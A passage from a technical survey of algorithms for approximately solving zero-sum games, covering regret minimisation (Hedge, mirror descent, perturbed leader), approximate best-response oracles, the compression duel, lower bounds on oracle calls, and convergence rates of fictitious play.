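The defender's choice between targets 2 and 3 depends only on target 2's lead, which is the accumulated gain from attacking target 2 minus that from attacking target 3. When the lead is below 3 ln 1.5 / η ≈ 18.26, she covers target 3, which raises it by 2. Otherwise she covers target 2, which lowers it by 3. The lead is 20 after ten rounds and then goes through 17, 19, 16, 18 and back to 20, so she repeats the cycle 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 until the end of the run. She never covers target 1, whose accumulated gain rises by 1 per round while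 the other two rise by 1.2 on average.

In total, she covers target 2 in 788 rounds and target 3 in 1,192. Her average strategy is (0, 0.398, 0.602), close to the minimax strategy (0, 0.4, 0.6). It loses at most 1.204, an error of 0.004. The attacker's average strategy is about (0.047, 0.570, 0.383) and guarantees him 1.188, an error of 0.012. Most of that error comes from the early rounds, when he still often attacked target 1. His best single-round strategy is the last one, about (0, 0.599, 0.401), which guarantees 1.197. The defender's last reply, however, covers only target 3 and would lose 2 to an attack on target 2.

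Both errors are well below the guaranteed 0.05. The attacker's regret is about 57, and the bound is 99. The defender's regret is negative, about −25, because she saw each of the attacker's strategies before replying and so did better than any fixed strategy would have. The duality gap is the sum of the two regrets divided by the 1,980 rounds, or about 0.016. It was already 0.052 after 500 rounds, so a program that checked the gap regularly could have stopped long before the worst-case bound required.

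### Payoffs with a wide range

If payoffs span an interval of length L, reaching an error of ε takes L² ln n / (2ε²) rounds. This quadratic dependence on L makes the method slow when a few outcomes have very large losses and the value of the game is small by comparison.

Hellerstein and colleagues change the update to aim for a relative error instead. In each round they divide the learner's gains by the largest gain available against the current reply, and at the end they weight that reply in inverse proportion to this largest gain. With an oracle whose replies are within a factor α of optimal, both players get strategies within a factor α(1 + ε) of the value. This takes on the order of α n ln n / ε² rounds, while the number of rounds for Hedge grows only with ln n. Some extra rounds are unavoidable, because in certain games with n strategies per player, every strategy of the responder with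 a small relative error mixes on the order of n pure strategies, and each round adds only one. In experiments on the box game, their method compared favourably with Freund and Schapire's.

### When the learner chooses from a polytope

Hedge keeps one weight for each pure strategy, so a learner with exponentially many of them cannot run it directly. The easiest fix is to let the other player learn, because the responder needs only a best-response oracle, however complicated the responder's polytope is. In the box game, for example, the hider learns.

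*Subgame Optimal and Prior-Independent Online Algorithms* (Hartline, Johnsen and Shah, 2024) applies the same approach to algorithm design. In its example, a skier decides each day whether to keep renting skis or to buy them, and an adversary chooses the probability of good weather. The designer wants the cost to be low relative to that of the best algorithm that knows this probability. The adversary runs a no-regret algorithm over a fine grid of probabilities, and the designer computes a best response to any mixture of them by backward induction, starting from the last day. For T days, the running time is T¹²/ε³ up to logarithmic factors.

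If both players have exponentially many pure strategies, the learner has to work with marginals. One method is projected gradient descent. Against xₜ, player 2's payoff changes at the rate gₜ = Mᵀxₜ, so he steps in the direction that lowers it and then moves to the nearest point of Y:

yₜ₊₁ = the point of Y closest to yₜ − ηgₜ.

Take any fixed strategy y*. Moving to the nearest point of Y never increases the distance to y*, because Y is convex, so

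‖yₜ₊₁ − y*‖² ≤ ‖yₜ − y*‖² − 2η gₜ·(yₜ − y*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Player 2's regret towards y* in round t is gₜ·(yₜ − y*). In the sum over all rounds, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηC²T/2, where D is the greatest distance from the starting point to any point of Y and C is the greatest length of any gₜ. With η = D/(C√T), this bound equals DC√T.

Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with another measure of how far apart two strategies are. For probability vectors, the usual choice is the relative entropy Σ yᵢ ln(yᵢ/zᵢ), and the resulting rule is Hedge. With 1,000 pure strategies and gains in [0,1], the regret bound is about 32√T for the squared distance and 1.9√T for relative entropy, so the squared distance needs about 290 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. These are worst-case bounds, and Farina and colleagues report that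 the squared distance often does much better in experiments on matrix games.

The slow step is the projection, which requires minimising a convex function over the polytope in every round. This is easy for some polytopes. For example, if a defender has k guards, the coverage probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to k. The projection shifts all coordinates by the same amount, cutting off any that would leave the interval, and chooses the amount so that they sum to k. *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases* (Gupta, Goemans and Jaillet, 2016) extends this idea to a family of polytopes that includes those of spanning trees. Its algorithm usually starts at 0 and raises together the coordinates where a small increase adds least to the objective. When a constraint becomes tight, the algorithm freezes the coordinates involved and continues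 with the others. For other polytopes, the program can use a general convex optimisation method, such as the ellipsoid method, but has to run it thousands of times.

Gupta and colleagues also show how to run Hedge itself on some of these games. Suppose two players each choose a spanning tree of a complete network with 20 nodes, and the payoff is the number of links the trees share. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ trees but only 190 links. Because the payoff is a sum over links, the weight of a tree is the product of its links' multipliers, so the program stores and updates only 190 multipliers. To find the probability that a random tree contains a given link, it needs the total weight of all the trees, which Kirchhoff's determinant formula gives exactly. The sampling method for Colonel Blotto uses the same idea, with a recurrence instead of the determinant.

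Neither projection nor counting works in every case. For rankings, Gupta and colleagues know of no projection algorithm as efficient as the one they give for trees, but randomised approximate counting works. In other games in the family their projection covers, counting would take exponentially many steps. A learner who can compute best responses but can neither project nor count can use a perturbed-leader method, which best responds to the opponent's past play plus random noise.

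### Poker and other game trees

In an extensive-form game, regret minimisation can be split across the decision points of the tree. Counterfactual regret minimisation runs a local no-regret rule at each decision point, with payoffs weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead there, and together these rules keep the regret of the whole strategy small. Farina and colleagues show that mirror descent splits up in the same way if one builds its distance from local distances, each multiplied by the probability that the player's own moves reach that decision point. Each update then takes one pass over the tree.

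Usually both players learn, so the bound with two regrets applies. A variant called CFR⁺ computed the near-optimal strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em that Bowling and colleagues published in 2015. CFR⁺ was also part of the program that beat leading professionals at the no-limit game in 2017. The proven bound on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but in practice the error often shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

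### Accuracy and the choice of method

Hedge's error after T rounds falls as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The three-target game would need about 198,000 rounds for a guaranteed error of 0.005. The ellipsoid method needs a fixed number of cuts for each further decimal digit of accuracy, so its running time grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε².

In Colonel Blotto with 100 troops and 10 battlefields, where the payoff is the share of battlefields won, Hedge over all 4.3 trillion allocations needs about 5,800 rounds for an error of 0.05, 145,000 for 0.01, and 14.5 million for 0.001. The ellipsoid method needs around 4.7 million cuts for each additional digit of accuracy, since shrinking an ellipsoid tenfold in each of 1,011 directions means halving its volume about 3,400 times, which takes about 1,400 cuts each time. The two counts are comparable at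 an error of about 0.001. But a cut takes much more computation than a round because of the nested membership checks, so the ellipsoid method becomes faster only at a considerably smaller error.

Learning is also better when best responses are only approximate and the learner can update exactly, since an oracle error of δ adds δ to the final error. The ellipsoid method is better when the answer must be exact, because a learner would have to get close enough to the value to single out one fraction. This could take a number of rounds exponential in the number of digits in the fraction's denominator.

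## When both players have only approximate best responses

The learner in the previous section needed an exact way to update his strategy, such as weights, projection or counting. In the compression duel, neither player has an exact update, and both can compute best responses only approximately. Immorlica and colleagues prove that approximate best responses for both players suffice to compute approximate minimax strategies. They simulate a repeated game in which each player responds in every round to a noisy version of the opponent's past play. This produces both the strategies and the value, while the ellipsoid method with an approximate separation oracle produces only the value.

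### Following a perturbed leader

The obvious rule is fictitious play, in which a player follows the leader, the strategy that has done best so far. An opponent can exploit this rule because it is predictable. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, give an example with two decisions. In the first round, decision 1 has loss 0 and decision 2 has loss ½. After that, the losses alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The leader then has loss 1 in every round, so the player loses 1 in nearly every round, while either fixed decision loses about ½ per round on average.

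Their remedy, which goes back to work by Hannan in the 1950s, is to add random noise to the totals before choosing. If the player adds a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 to each total, the decision about to incur a loss of 1 has the lower noisy total with probability 0.549, so her average loss per round is 0.549. With noise between 0 and 100, it is 0.505. But more noise also makes her slower to react when one decision really is better.

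A player needs only a best-response oracle to follow the perturbed leader. For example, a driver who chooses a route every day can add noise to the total time recorded on each road and compute the shortest path, without listing the exponentially many routes. Kalai and Vempala prove that the expected regret after T rounds grows only as √T, with one oracle call per round. The player should draw fresh noise in every round, because an opponent who reacts to her moves could otherwise work out the noise.

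### Two approximate oracles

To apply this to a bilinear game, we scale the coordinates of both polytopes to lie between 0 and 1, and let n be the larger of the two numbers of coordinates. Player 1's oracle accepts any vector y with entries between 0 and 1, whether or not it is a strategy, and returns an ε-best response to it. Player 2 has a corresponding oracle. (The printed definition compares the reply with the minimum payoff instead of the maximum, a condition that every strategy meets.) Let C be the largest absolute payoff of any strategy against any vector with entries between 0 and 1. To reply to a vector with entries above 1, such as a sum of many plays, the program first divides it by its largest entry. This doesn't change the best response, but the possible error against the original vector becomes ε times that entry.

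In round t, player 1 does the following:

1. Draw N noise vectors, with every coordinate uniform between 0 and s.
2. Add each of them to y₁ + … + yₜ₋₁, the sum of player 2's past plays.
3. Call the oracle on each of the N sums and play the average of the replies.

Player 2 does the same with player 1's past plays. The printed formula sums the player's own plays, but the oracle takes the opponent's as input. After T rounds, the program returns each player's average strategy. If the oracle returns pure strategies, the average is already written as a lottery over them, so no rounding procedure is needed.

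To bound player 1's regret, we compare her with an imaginary player who also knows the current round's play and replies to r + y₁ + … + yₜ in round t, where r is the noise. We treat r as the opponent's play in an added round 0. If the oracle is exact, the imaginary player earns at least as much over rounds 0 to T as any fixed strategy. To prove this, we start with the best fixed strategy for these rounds, which is also the imaginary player's reply in round T. Her reply in round T − 1 is best for rounds 0 to T − 1, so switching to it in those rounds cannot lower the total. Repeating this for earlier rounds produces her actual sequence of replies. Any strategy's payoff in round 0 lies between −Cs and Cs, so over rounds 1 to T the imaginary player earns at most 2Cs less than the best fixed strategy.

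The real player replies without knowing yₜ, but the noise keeps the resulting loss small. The noisy sum is a uniformly random point in a cube of side s, whether or not it includes yₜ. Including yₜ shifts the cube by at most 1 in each of the n coordinates, so the two cubes overlap in all but at most a fraction n/s of their volume. The average reply is the same on the overlap, and the payoffs differ by at most 2C elsewhere, so the real player earns at most 2Cn/s less per round than the imaginary one.

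The oracle's error affects the switching argument. Each switch compares two replies to a sum whose entries can be as large as T + s, so it can lose up to ε(T + s), and there are T switches. With s = √(nT) and T ≥ n, the regret is at most

4C√(nT) + 3εT²,

which includes a small allowance for averaging only N replies. The final error is at most the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T, so both average strategies are within

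8C√(n/T) + 6εT

of optimal. More rounds shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Immorlica and colleagues choose T to make the two equal, which gives an error of about 14.5 (C²nε)^(1/3). They state the result with the constant 24. (In their statement the letter m stands for the dimension, although earlier in the paper it counts inequalities. The number of facets does not affect the error.)

### What the lemma requires of the oracle

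Suppose C = 1, n = 100 and the target error is 0.1. The formulas give T = 2.56 million rounds and noise of up to 16,000 in each coordinate. Each player loses 0.0125 per round because the noise distorts the totals, another 0.0125 because she does not know the current play, and up to 0.025 to oracle error. The total for both players is at most 0.1. The oracle error ε must then be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the printed constant. With exact oracles, 640,000 rounds would be enough.

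If ε is larger than about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, the lemma guarantees nothing, because with payoffs between −1 and 1 every strategy is already within 2 of the value. Running the algorithm longer does not help, since the term 6εT grows with T.

The proof also uses far more noisy replies than necessary. It sets N on the order of 1/ε², which in this example is about 10¹⁸ oracle calls per player per round. Sampling errors mostly cancel across rounds, so a single noisy reply per round adds less than 0.004 to the final error with probability at least 98%. This follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound for sums of bounded random terms that have mean zero given the earlier terms.

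Kalai and Vempala found the same problem with relative errors. If the loss of an oracle's reply is at most α times the minimum, the switching argument adds a factor of α at every step, so it bounds the player's total loss only by α^T times that of the best fixed action. For α = 1.01 and 1,000 rounds, this factor is about 21,000. When an approximation algorithm can be made as accurate as desired, they set its relative error to the target divided by 6T. For a target of 0.1 and 2.56 million rounds, this is 6.5 × 10⁻⁹, close to the figure from the lemma.

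An approximate oracle's errors can build up in actual play as well as in the proof. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) gives an example with n decisions. All of them have loss 1 for the first T/n rounds, and then each in turn has loss 1 for T/n rounds while the others have loss 0. The decision that currently has loss 1 has a total loss of at most 2T/n, and no decision's total is below T/n, so an oracle with α = 2 may return it every time. The player then loses 1 per round, while every fixed decision loses about 2/n per round on average. Adding noise on the order of √T to the totals makes no real difference once T/n is much larger than √T. The paper constructs a similar failure for the standard greedy algorithm for set cover, the problem of choosing a minimum-weight collection of sets that together contain every item.

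A small additive error allows a milder version of this sequence. Suppose that an oracle may return any decision whose average cost is within ε of the lowest, and that all decisions cost nothing for a long initial stretch. Then each decision except the last costs 1 in turn, for as long as the oracle may still return it. Without noise, the average regret is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.094 for n = 100 and ε = 0.001. This ε is about 300,000 times larger than the lemma allows for a similar target, so the lemma's requirement may be much stricter than necessary.

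### The compression duel

Immorlica and colleagues use their lemma to solve the compression duel, where the n items are the leaves of each player's tree. Let y(i, k) be the probability that the opponent puts item i at depth k. As in the ranking duel, with depth in place of position, putting item i at depth j is worth

p(i) · (½ y(i, j) + Σₖ﹥ⱼ y(i, k)),

and a best response is the tree with the highest total. (The printed payoff formula has j instead of k in the last sum.)

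The Kraft inequality turns the choice of a tree into a choice of numbers. A binary tree with leaves at depths d₁, …, dₙ exists exactly when

2^(−d₁) + … + 2^(−dₙ) ≤ 1.

The player therefore picks one depth for each item, where depth j uses 2⁻ʲ of a budget of 1, and maximises the total value. This is the multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one must take exactly one object from each of several lists without exceeding a weight limit.

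The earlier example had items with probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and an opponent whose Huffman tree puts them at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. In twelfths, the values are:

| | Depth 1 (weight 1/2) | Depth 2 (weight 1/4) | Depth 3 (weight 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The best choice is the tree that beat Huffman's in that example, with item 2 at depth 1, item 3 at depth 2 and the other two at depth 3. It uses the whole budget and is worth (4 + 2 + 1 + 0)/12 = 7/12. Swapping items 3 and 4 gives the same total.

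Solving the knapsack problem exactly with a table of all possible total weights would take exponential time, because the weights can be as small as 2^(−(n−1)). But the problem has a fully polynomial approximation scheme, an algorithm that reaches any relative error η in time polynomial in n and 1/η. A simple version rounds the values to multiples of a small unit and computes, for each i and each possible total value, the least weight of any subset of the first i items with that value. The values are nonnegative for any nonnegative vector y, so this oracle also works on the noisy sums that are not strategies.

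The result is a polynomial-time but impractical algorithm for approximate minimax strategies. With 20 items and depths from 1 to 19, there are 380 coordinates, and C can be as large as 18.5. For an error of 0.1, the lemma then requires ε to be at most about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Kalai and Vempala's overlap argument improves this bound because it depends on the sum of the entries in each play, not the number of coordinates. Here that sum is 20, since each item's depth probabilities add up to 1, so ε can be as large as about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

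The method also works when a code may leave out some items, which then count as infinitely deep. The player takes at most one object from each list instead of exactly one. Huffman's algorithm does very badly in this variant. For example, if one of two items has probability 1, the Huffman tree still puts it at depth 1, so an opponent who encodes only that item, at the root, always wins.

### Oracles that reach only a fraction of the optimum

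For many NP-hard problems, the best known algorithms guarantee only a constant-factor approximation. Kakade and colleagues evaluate a player who relies on such an algorithm by α-regret, which for costs is the player's average cost minus α times the average cost of the best fixed decision. They show how to make α-regret vanish with any α-approximation algorithm.

Their method is a form of projected gradient descent. Let αX be the polytope X with every point multiplied by α. For any nonnegative cost vector, the oracle returns a point of X whose cost is at most α times the minimum over X, which equals the minimum over αX. The oracle therefore does at least as well as an exact optimiser over αX. So the learner takes gradient steps and projects onto αX, and her regret is measured against α times the cost of the best fixed point in X.

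The program computes the projection using only the oracle. Let z be the point after the gradient step, and let q be a guess at the projection, starting at the learner's previous point. The program calls the oracle with the cost vector q − z. If the reply has only a slightly lower cost than q under this vector, q is a good enough projection. Otherwise the program moves q a small fraction λ of the way towards the reply and adds the reply to a lottery with weight λ. The final q may lie outside X, so the learner plays the lottery instead, which contains only strategies in X and has a cost no higher than that of q under every allowed cost vector.

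The vector q − z can have negative entries, which many approximation algorithms do not accept. The program sets these entries to 0 for the call, then adds to the reply a long vector that is positive exactly where q − z is negative. The corrected point has a small inner product with q − z, as the projection requires. Its inner product with any nonnegative cost vector is at least as large as the original reply's, so the lottery keeps its guarantee.

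After T rounds, the average α-regret is at most (α + 2)RW/√T, where R and W are the maximum lengths of the decision and cost vectors. Each round takes up to 4(α + 2)²T oracle calls. For α = 1.5, reducing the average α-regret to 1% of RW takes 122,500 rounds of up to 6 million calls each, for a total of up to about 7 × 10¹¹ calls.

Garber (2017), in *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms*, reduces the number of calls by computing the projection with the ellipsoid method coupled to a second cutting method that resembles gradient descent. He gives one version with few calls per round and another with few rounds, and both make about the same total number of calls. With an exact oracle, one call per round is enough. Garber and Hazan, in *Playing Non-linear Games with Linear Oracles*, show this for polytopes even when the costs are convex rather than linear. The table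 leaves out constants and the dependence on the dimension.

| Method | Average regret after T rounds | Calls per round | Total calls for average regret ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle, perturbed leader | T^(−1/2) | 1 | 1/ρ² |
| Kakade and colleagues | T^(−1/2) | T | 1/ρ⁴ |
| Garber, few rounds | T^(−1/2) | √T log T | 1/ρ³, times a logarithm |
| Garber, few calls per round | T^(−1/3) | log T | 1/ρ³, times a logarithm |

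These are results about regret, and the averaging argument turns them into a guarantee for games with nonnegative payoffs. Suppose that player 1's oracle earns at least a fraction β of the best payoff, and that player 2's oracle pays at most α times the least possible. If both play with average regret at most ρ in this weaker sense, the average payoff A satisfies

β · (max over x of xᵀMȳ) − ρ ≤ A ≤ α · (min over y of x̄ᵀMy) + ρ.

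The maximum is at least the value v and the minimum is at most v. Player 1's average strategy x̄ therefore guarantees an average payoff of at least (βv − 2ρ)/α, and player 2's average strategy ȳ keeps player 1's average payoff to at most (αv + 2ρ)/β. As ρ shrinks, both guarantees come within a factor α/β of v.

For example, suppose player 2 chooses a delivery route that visits every town and returns to its start. Player 1 divides the towns into two zones and collects a toll, fixed for each road, whenever the route crosses between zones. Player 1's best response is a maximum cut, which an algorithm by Goemans and Williamson approximates to within a factor of 0.878. Player 2's best response is a travelling salesman tour, which Christofides's algorithm approximates to within a factor of 1.5. The factor for the game is 1.5/0.878, or about 1.71. Player 1 can guarantee about 59% of the game's value,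 and player 2 can hold the expected toll to about 171% of that value.

Such a guarantee can be weak, and its strength depends on where the zero of the payoffs lies. In a duel with value ½, a factor of 2 would permit a strategy that wins only a quarter of the time. If only one player's oracle is approximate and the other player can learn exactly, the factor is α alone, as in the search games of Hellerstein and colleagues.

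Some approximation algorithms also work with the perturbed leader directly. Kalai and Vempala show that it is enough for the reply to be, on average, within a factor α of the exact solution in every coordinate, rather than only in total. They list the Goemans–Williamson algorithm as an example. Player 1 in the toll game could therefore use this simpler method.

Kakade and colleagues' projection also keeps additive errors from accumulating. The perturbed leader calls the oracle on the sum of all past plays, while the projection calls it on q − z, which is never longer than one gradient step. Suppose the oracle accepts vectors with entries of either sign and has error at most ε on vectors as long as the longest payoff vector. The program scales q − z up to that length before calling the oracle, so the error for q − z itself is proportionally smaller. Carrying this error through their proof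 with α = 1 adds at most ε per round to each player's regret, so the final error is at most 2ε plus terms that vanish as T grows.

The knapsack oracle can accept negative entries, because adding a constant to all of one item's values changes every tree's total by the same amount. For the compression duel, an oracle error of a few hundredths, rather than 5 × 10⁻¹¹, is therefore enough for a final error of 0.1. However, the number of oracle calls per round can grow in proportion to T.

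### Games without a bilinear form

The overlap argument for the perturbed leader relies on linear payoffs, because the noise and the opponent's plays must be vectors of the same kind. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan, 2019) extends the method to losses that are bounded and do not change too steeply. Neither the losses nor the learner's d-dimensional set of choices needs to be convex. In each round the learner chooses the point w in this set that minimises the sum of all past losses minus σ·w, where σ is a vector of random numbers from an exponential distribution.

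This linear noise cannot hide a whole loss function, so Agarwal and colleagues show directly that adding the latest loss rarely moves the chosen point far. If one coordinate of σ increases enough, the same coordinate of the minimiser falls by at most a small margin δ, whether or not the sum includes the latest loss. When the noise is spread widely, such an increase hardly changes its distribution, so the minimisers with and without the latest loss are close on average. The method's total regret grows as T^(2/3) times a polynomial in d, and as √T when d = 1. Reaching an average regret of ρ therefore takes a number of rounds polynomial in d and 1/ρ.

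If both players learn this way, their past plays form an approximate equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a probability distribution over the points played in the T rounds, because without bilinear payoffs the average point is no longer equivalent to the mixture. Agarwal and colleagues mention generative adversarial networks as an application, where one neural network produces artificial data, such as images, and another tries to tell it from real data. But their method needs an oracle that returns an exact minimiser, which is a strong assumption for neural networks.

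The oracle also has to accept the linear term, which matters for games with no visible structure. Hazan and Koren (2015) prove in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that if each player has N pure strategies and an ordinary exact best-response oracle, approximating the value can take time on the order of √N, up to logarithmic factors. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this bound by placing the N strategies at the corners of a cube with about log₂ N dimensions and adding the noise there. The number of oracle calls is then polynomial in log N. But an oracle that can only find a best response to a mixture of the opponent's strategies cannot account for that noise.

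## How many best-response calls are needed

Hazan and Koren proved that approximating the value of an N × N game with no known structure takes time of order at least √N, even with best responses. The matrix entries are between 0 and 1. An algorithm can look up any entry, or it can submit a mixed strategy, as a list of pure strategies with their probabilities, and receive a best response. Each lookup, each response and each item written in a list takes one unit of time. With lookups alone, the approximation takes time of order N. Best responses reduce this to order √N, so the lower bound is tight except for logarithmic factors.

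### The square-root limit

To reach √N, both players follow a no-regret rule that, unlike Hedge, doesn't keep a weight for each of the N pure strategies. It concentrates on the pure strategies that have been the leader at the end of some round. Before a game of T rounds, the player draws about 2√N log T pure strategies at random. With probability at least 1 − 1/√T, the sample contains one of the √N strategies whose last round as leader comes latest. Suppose this strategy, s, leads for the last time in round T₀.

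Since s is the leader in round T₀, it is the best fixed strategy up to then, and a version of Hedge that runs only on the sample does nearly as well as s. After T₀, at most √N different strategies lead, and a separate routine that keeps weights only for recent leaders handles those rounds. The player does not know T₀, so a small extra copy of Hedge learns which routine to follow. The average regret is of order N^(1/4)/√T, so reaching error ε takes time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the proof is 240², or 57,600, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

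The lower bound comes from a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. A function assigns a height to each of the N corners of a cube with log₂ N dimensions, and it has a single peak, so every other corner has a higher neighbour. Any method for deciding whether the peak's height is even or odd must inspect on the order of √N/log² N corners for some such function. In Hazan and Koren's game, each player names a corner. Player 2 receives 1 if his corner is higher and 0 otherwise, except that if both players name the peak, he receives 1/4 if its height is even and 3/4 if it is odd. Naming the peak is the equilibrium strategy for both players, so an algorithm that finds the game's value to within less than 1/4 also solves Aldous's problem.

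Best responses hardly help here. If the opponent mixes over a list of corners that leaves out the peak, the highest corner among their neighbours beats every corner on the list, so the oracle may return that neighbour. The algorithm could have found it by inspecting the log₂ N neighbours of each listed corner, so each listed corner gives it no more than log₂ N inspections would. The total time must therefore be at least of order √N/log³ N.

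### Why compact games escape it

The bound counts time, including the time to write down mixed strategies. A single call on the uniform mixture of all N corners would return the peak, but writing that mixture takes N steps. In a bilinear game over a polytope, such a mixture can be written as a single point with a modest number of coordinates, so calls like this take little time.

For the ranking duel with 20 pages, √N is about 1.6 billion, but a linear programme with 440 variables solves the game. The search game has no comparably small bilinear form when all the corners have different heights, because its payoff matrix then has rank N − 1 and a bilinear form with n coordinates can only produce a matrix of rank n or less.

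Another way around the limit is to restrict the opponent. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner who faces a new situation each round, where no situation is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution that the learner can sample. A perturbed-leader method then needs one oracle call per round and a number of rounds polynomial in 1/σ. A learner who must choose a strategy before seeing the situation still needs time of order 1/√σ. If the reference distribution is uniform over N situations, setting σ = 1/N allows any opponent, and this lower bound is again of order √N.

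The number of calls also depends on whether the algorithm knows the payoffs. *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2018) studies an algorithm that submits a mixed strategy and learns only which pure strategy is the best reply. In the coin game of Karlin and Peres, the chooser's best reply switches from the right hand to the left when the hider uses his left hand with probability 2/3. Such an algorithm can approximate this point by binary search, and ten queries narrow it to an interval of length about 0.001. No finite number of these queries is guaranteed to find it exactly. The paper extends the search to more dimensions. If one player has a constant number of pure strategies and the other has n, an ε-equilibrium can be found with a number of queries polynomial in n and log(1/ε). Methods that know M,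 such as the ellipsoid method, can compute exact equilibria because each reply gives them a linear inequality.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which both players follow the leader, in 1951. It needs one call per player per round and no weights, noise or projection. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Her proof bounds the duality gap after t rounds by a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of pure strategies. For the ranking duel with 20 pages, m + n − 2 is about 4.9 × 10¹⁸, so the bound is useless there. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t.

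Rock-paper-scissors fits the conjecture. If both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After t = 9k² rounds, the best reply to the opponent's past moves would have earned 2k in total. The gap is twice that total divided by t, or 4/(3√t), so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 17,800 rounds.

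Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture in 2014. In their game, both players pick a number from 1 to n, and player 1 wins 1 if the numbers match. If an adversary breaks ties between best responses, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). But with a fixed priority order for ties, the gap shrinks at the rate 1/√t, so it remained open whether such slow convergence requires adversarial tie-breaking.

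*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a 10 × 10 game in which fictitious play has no ties after the first round, yet the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting scores. The players stay in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies restore the conditions for another slow stretch. The k-th stretch lasts on the order of k² rounds, so k stretches take about k³ rounds. By then the best reply's total gain is of order k², and dividing by the number of rounds gives 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

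Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that fictitious play can be slower still. For every k ≥ 2 they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player whose gap shrinks at the rate t^(−1/k), up to constant factors. After a prescribed first move, every best response is unique. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, and each step from k to k + 1 adds 2k + 3 actions. The new payoffs make the players repeat long stretches of the smaller game, each time from a higher score. Abernethy et al. also checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

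| k | Actions per player | Gap after t rounds | Extra rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

No single power of t therefore bounds the gap for all games. The slowest known convergence for n actions without ties has exponent about 1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows an exponent as small as about 1/(2n), and nobody knows which is closer to the worst case. Nobody has characterised the games in which play converges at Karlin's rate.

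The slow rates come from the jumps between pure strategies. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts that Christopher Harris proved in 1998 that a continuous-time version of fictitious play has a gap of order 1/t. Several newer variants are designed to recover some of this speed. In anticipatory fictitious play, for example, each player responds to the opponent's record plus the move the opponent would make next.

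### Frank–Wolfe steps and the shape of the polytope

Fictitious play resembles an optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. To minimise a smooth convex function over a polytope, the method repeatedly finds the vertex that minimises the function's linear approximation at the current point, then moves part of the way towards that vertex. Finding the vertex takes one best-response call, and the error after t steps is of order 1/t. But a player in a zero-sum game minimises the payoff of the opponent's best reply. This function has a kink wherever the best reply changes, so the 1/t guarantee does not apply.

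*Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer, 2023) uses Frank–Wolfe steps to compute the projection inside a no-regret rule. Frank–Wolfe works here because the squared distance to a point is smooth, but the basic version zigzags when the nearest point lies on a face of the polytope. A variant with "away steps" can also move directly away from a vertex that has too much weight. It needs on the order of (D²/δ²) log(D/ε) best-response calls to reach an error of ε, where D is the diameter of the polytope and δ is its facial distance, the smallest distance between any face and the convex hull of the vertices outside that face.

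A very flat polytope has a small facial distance δ and can need many calls. Chakrabarti and colleagues show that δ is at least 1/√n for any polytope in n coordinates that is described by equations and nonnegativity conditions and whose vertices contain only zeros and ones. This covers mixed strategies in matrix games, flows, rankings, and strategies in game trees. For rankings of 20 pages, D² is 40 and δ² is at least 1/400, so D²/δ² is at most 16,000. This bound is polynomial, but it is large for a step that the player repeats in every round.

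In this rule, each player predicts that the next payoff vector will equal the last one, takes a gradient step that includes this prediction, and projects the result with an error of at most 1/t² in round t. The number of best-response calls per projection grows with the logarithm of the inverse error, so round t needs O(log t) calls. The projection errors over all rounds add up to less than 2.

The prediction keeps the total regret below a constant. Each player's regret is at most a constant, plus η times the sum of the squared changes in the payoff vectors that the player faces, minus 1/(4η) times the sum of the squared changes in the player's own strategy, where η is the step size. If the payoff matrix is scaled suitably, player 1's payoff vector changes by no more than player 2's strategy does, and vice versa. For η up to ½, each player's negative term therefore cancels the other's positive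 term when the regrets are added. This leaves only the constants, so the duality gap after T rounds is of order 1/T. In terms of the total number of calls K, the gap is of order (log K)/K, compared with 1/√K for the perturbed leader.

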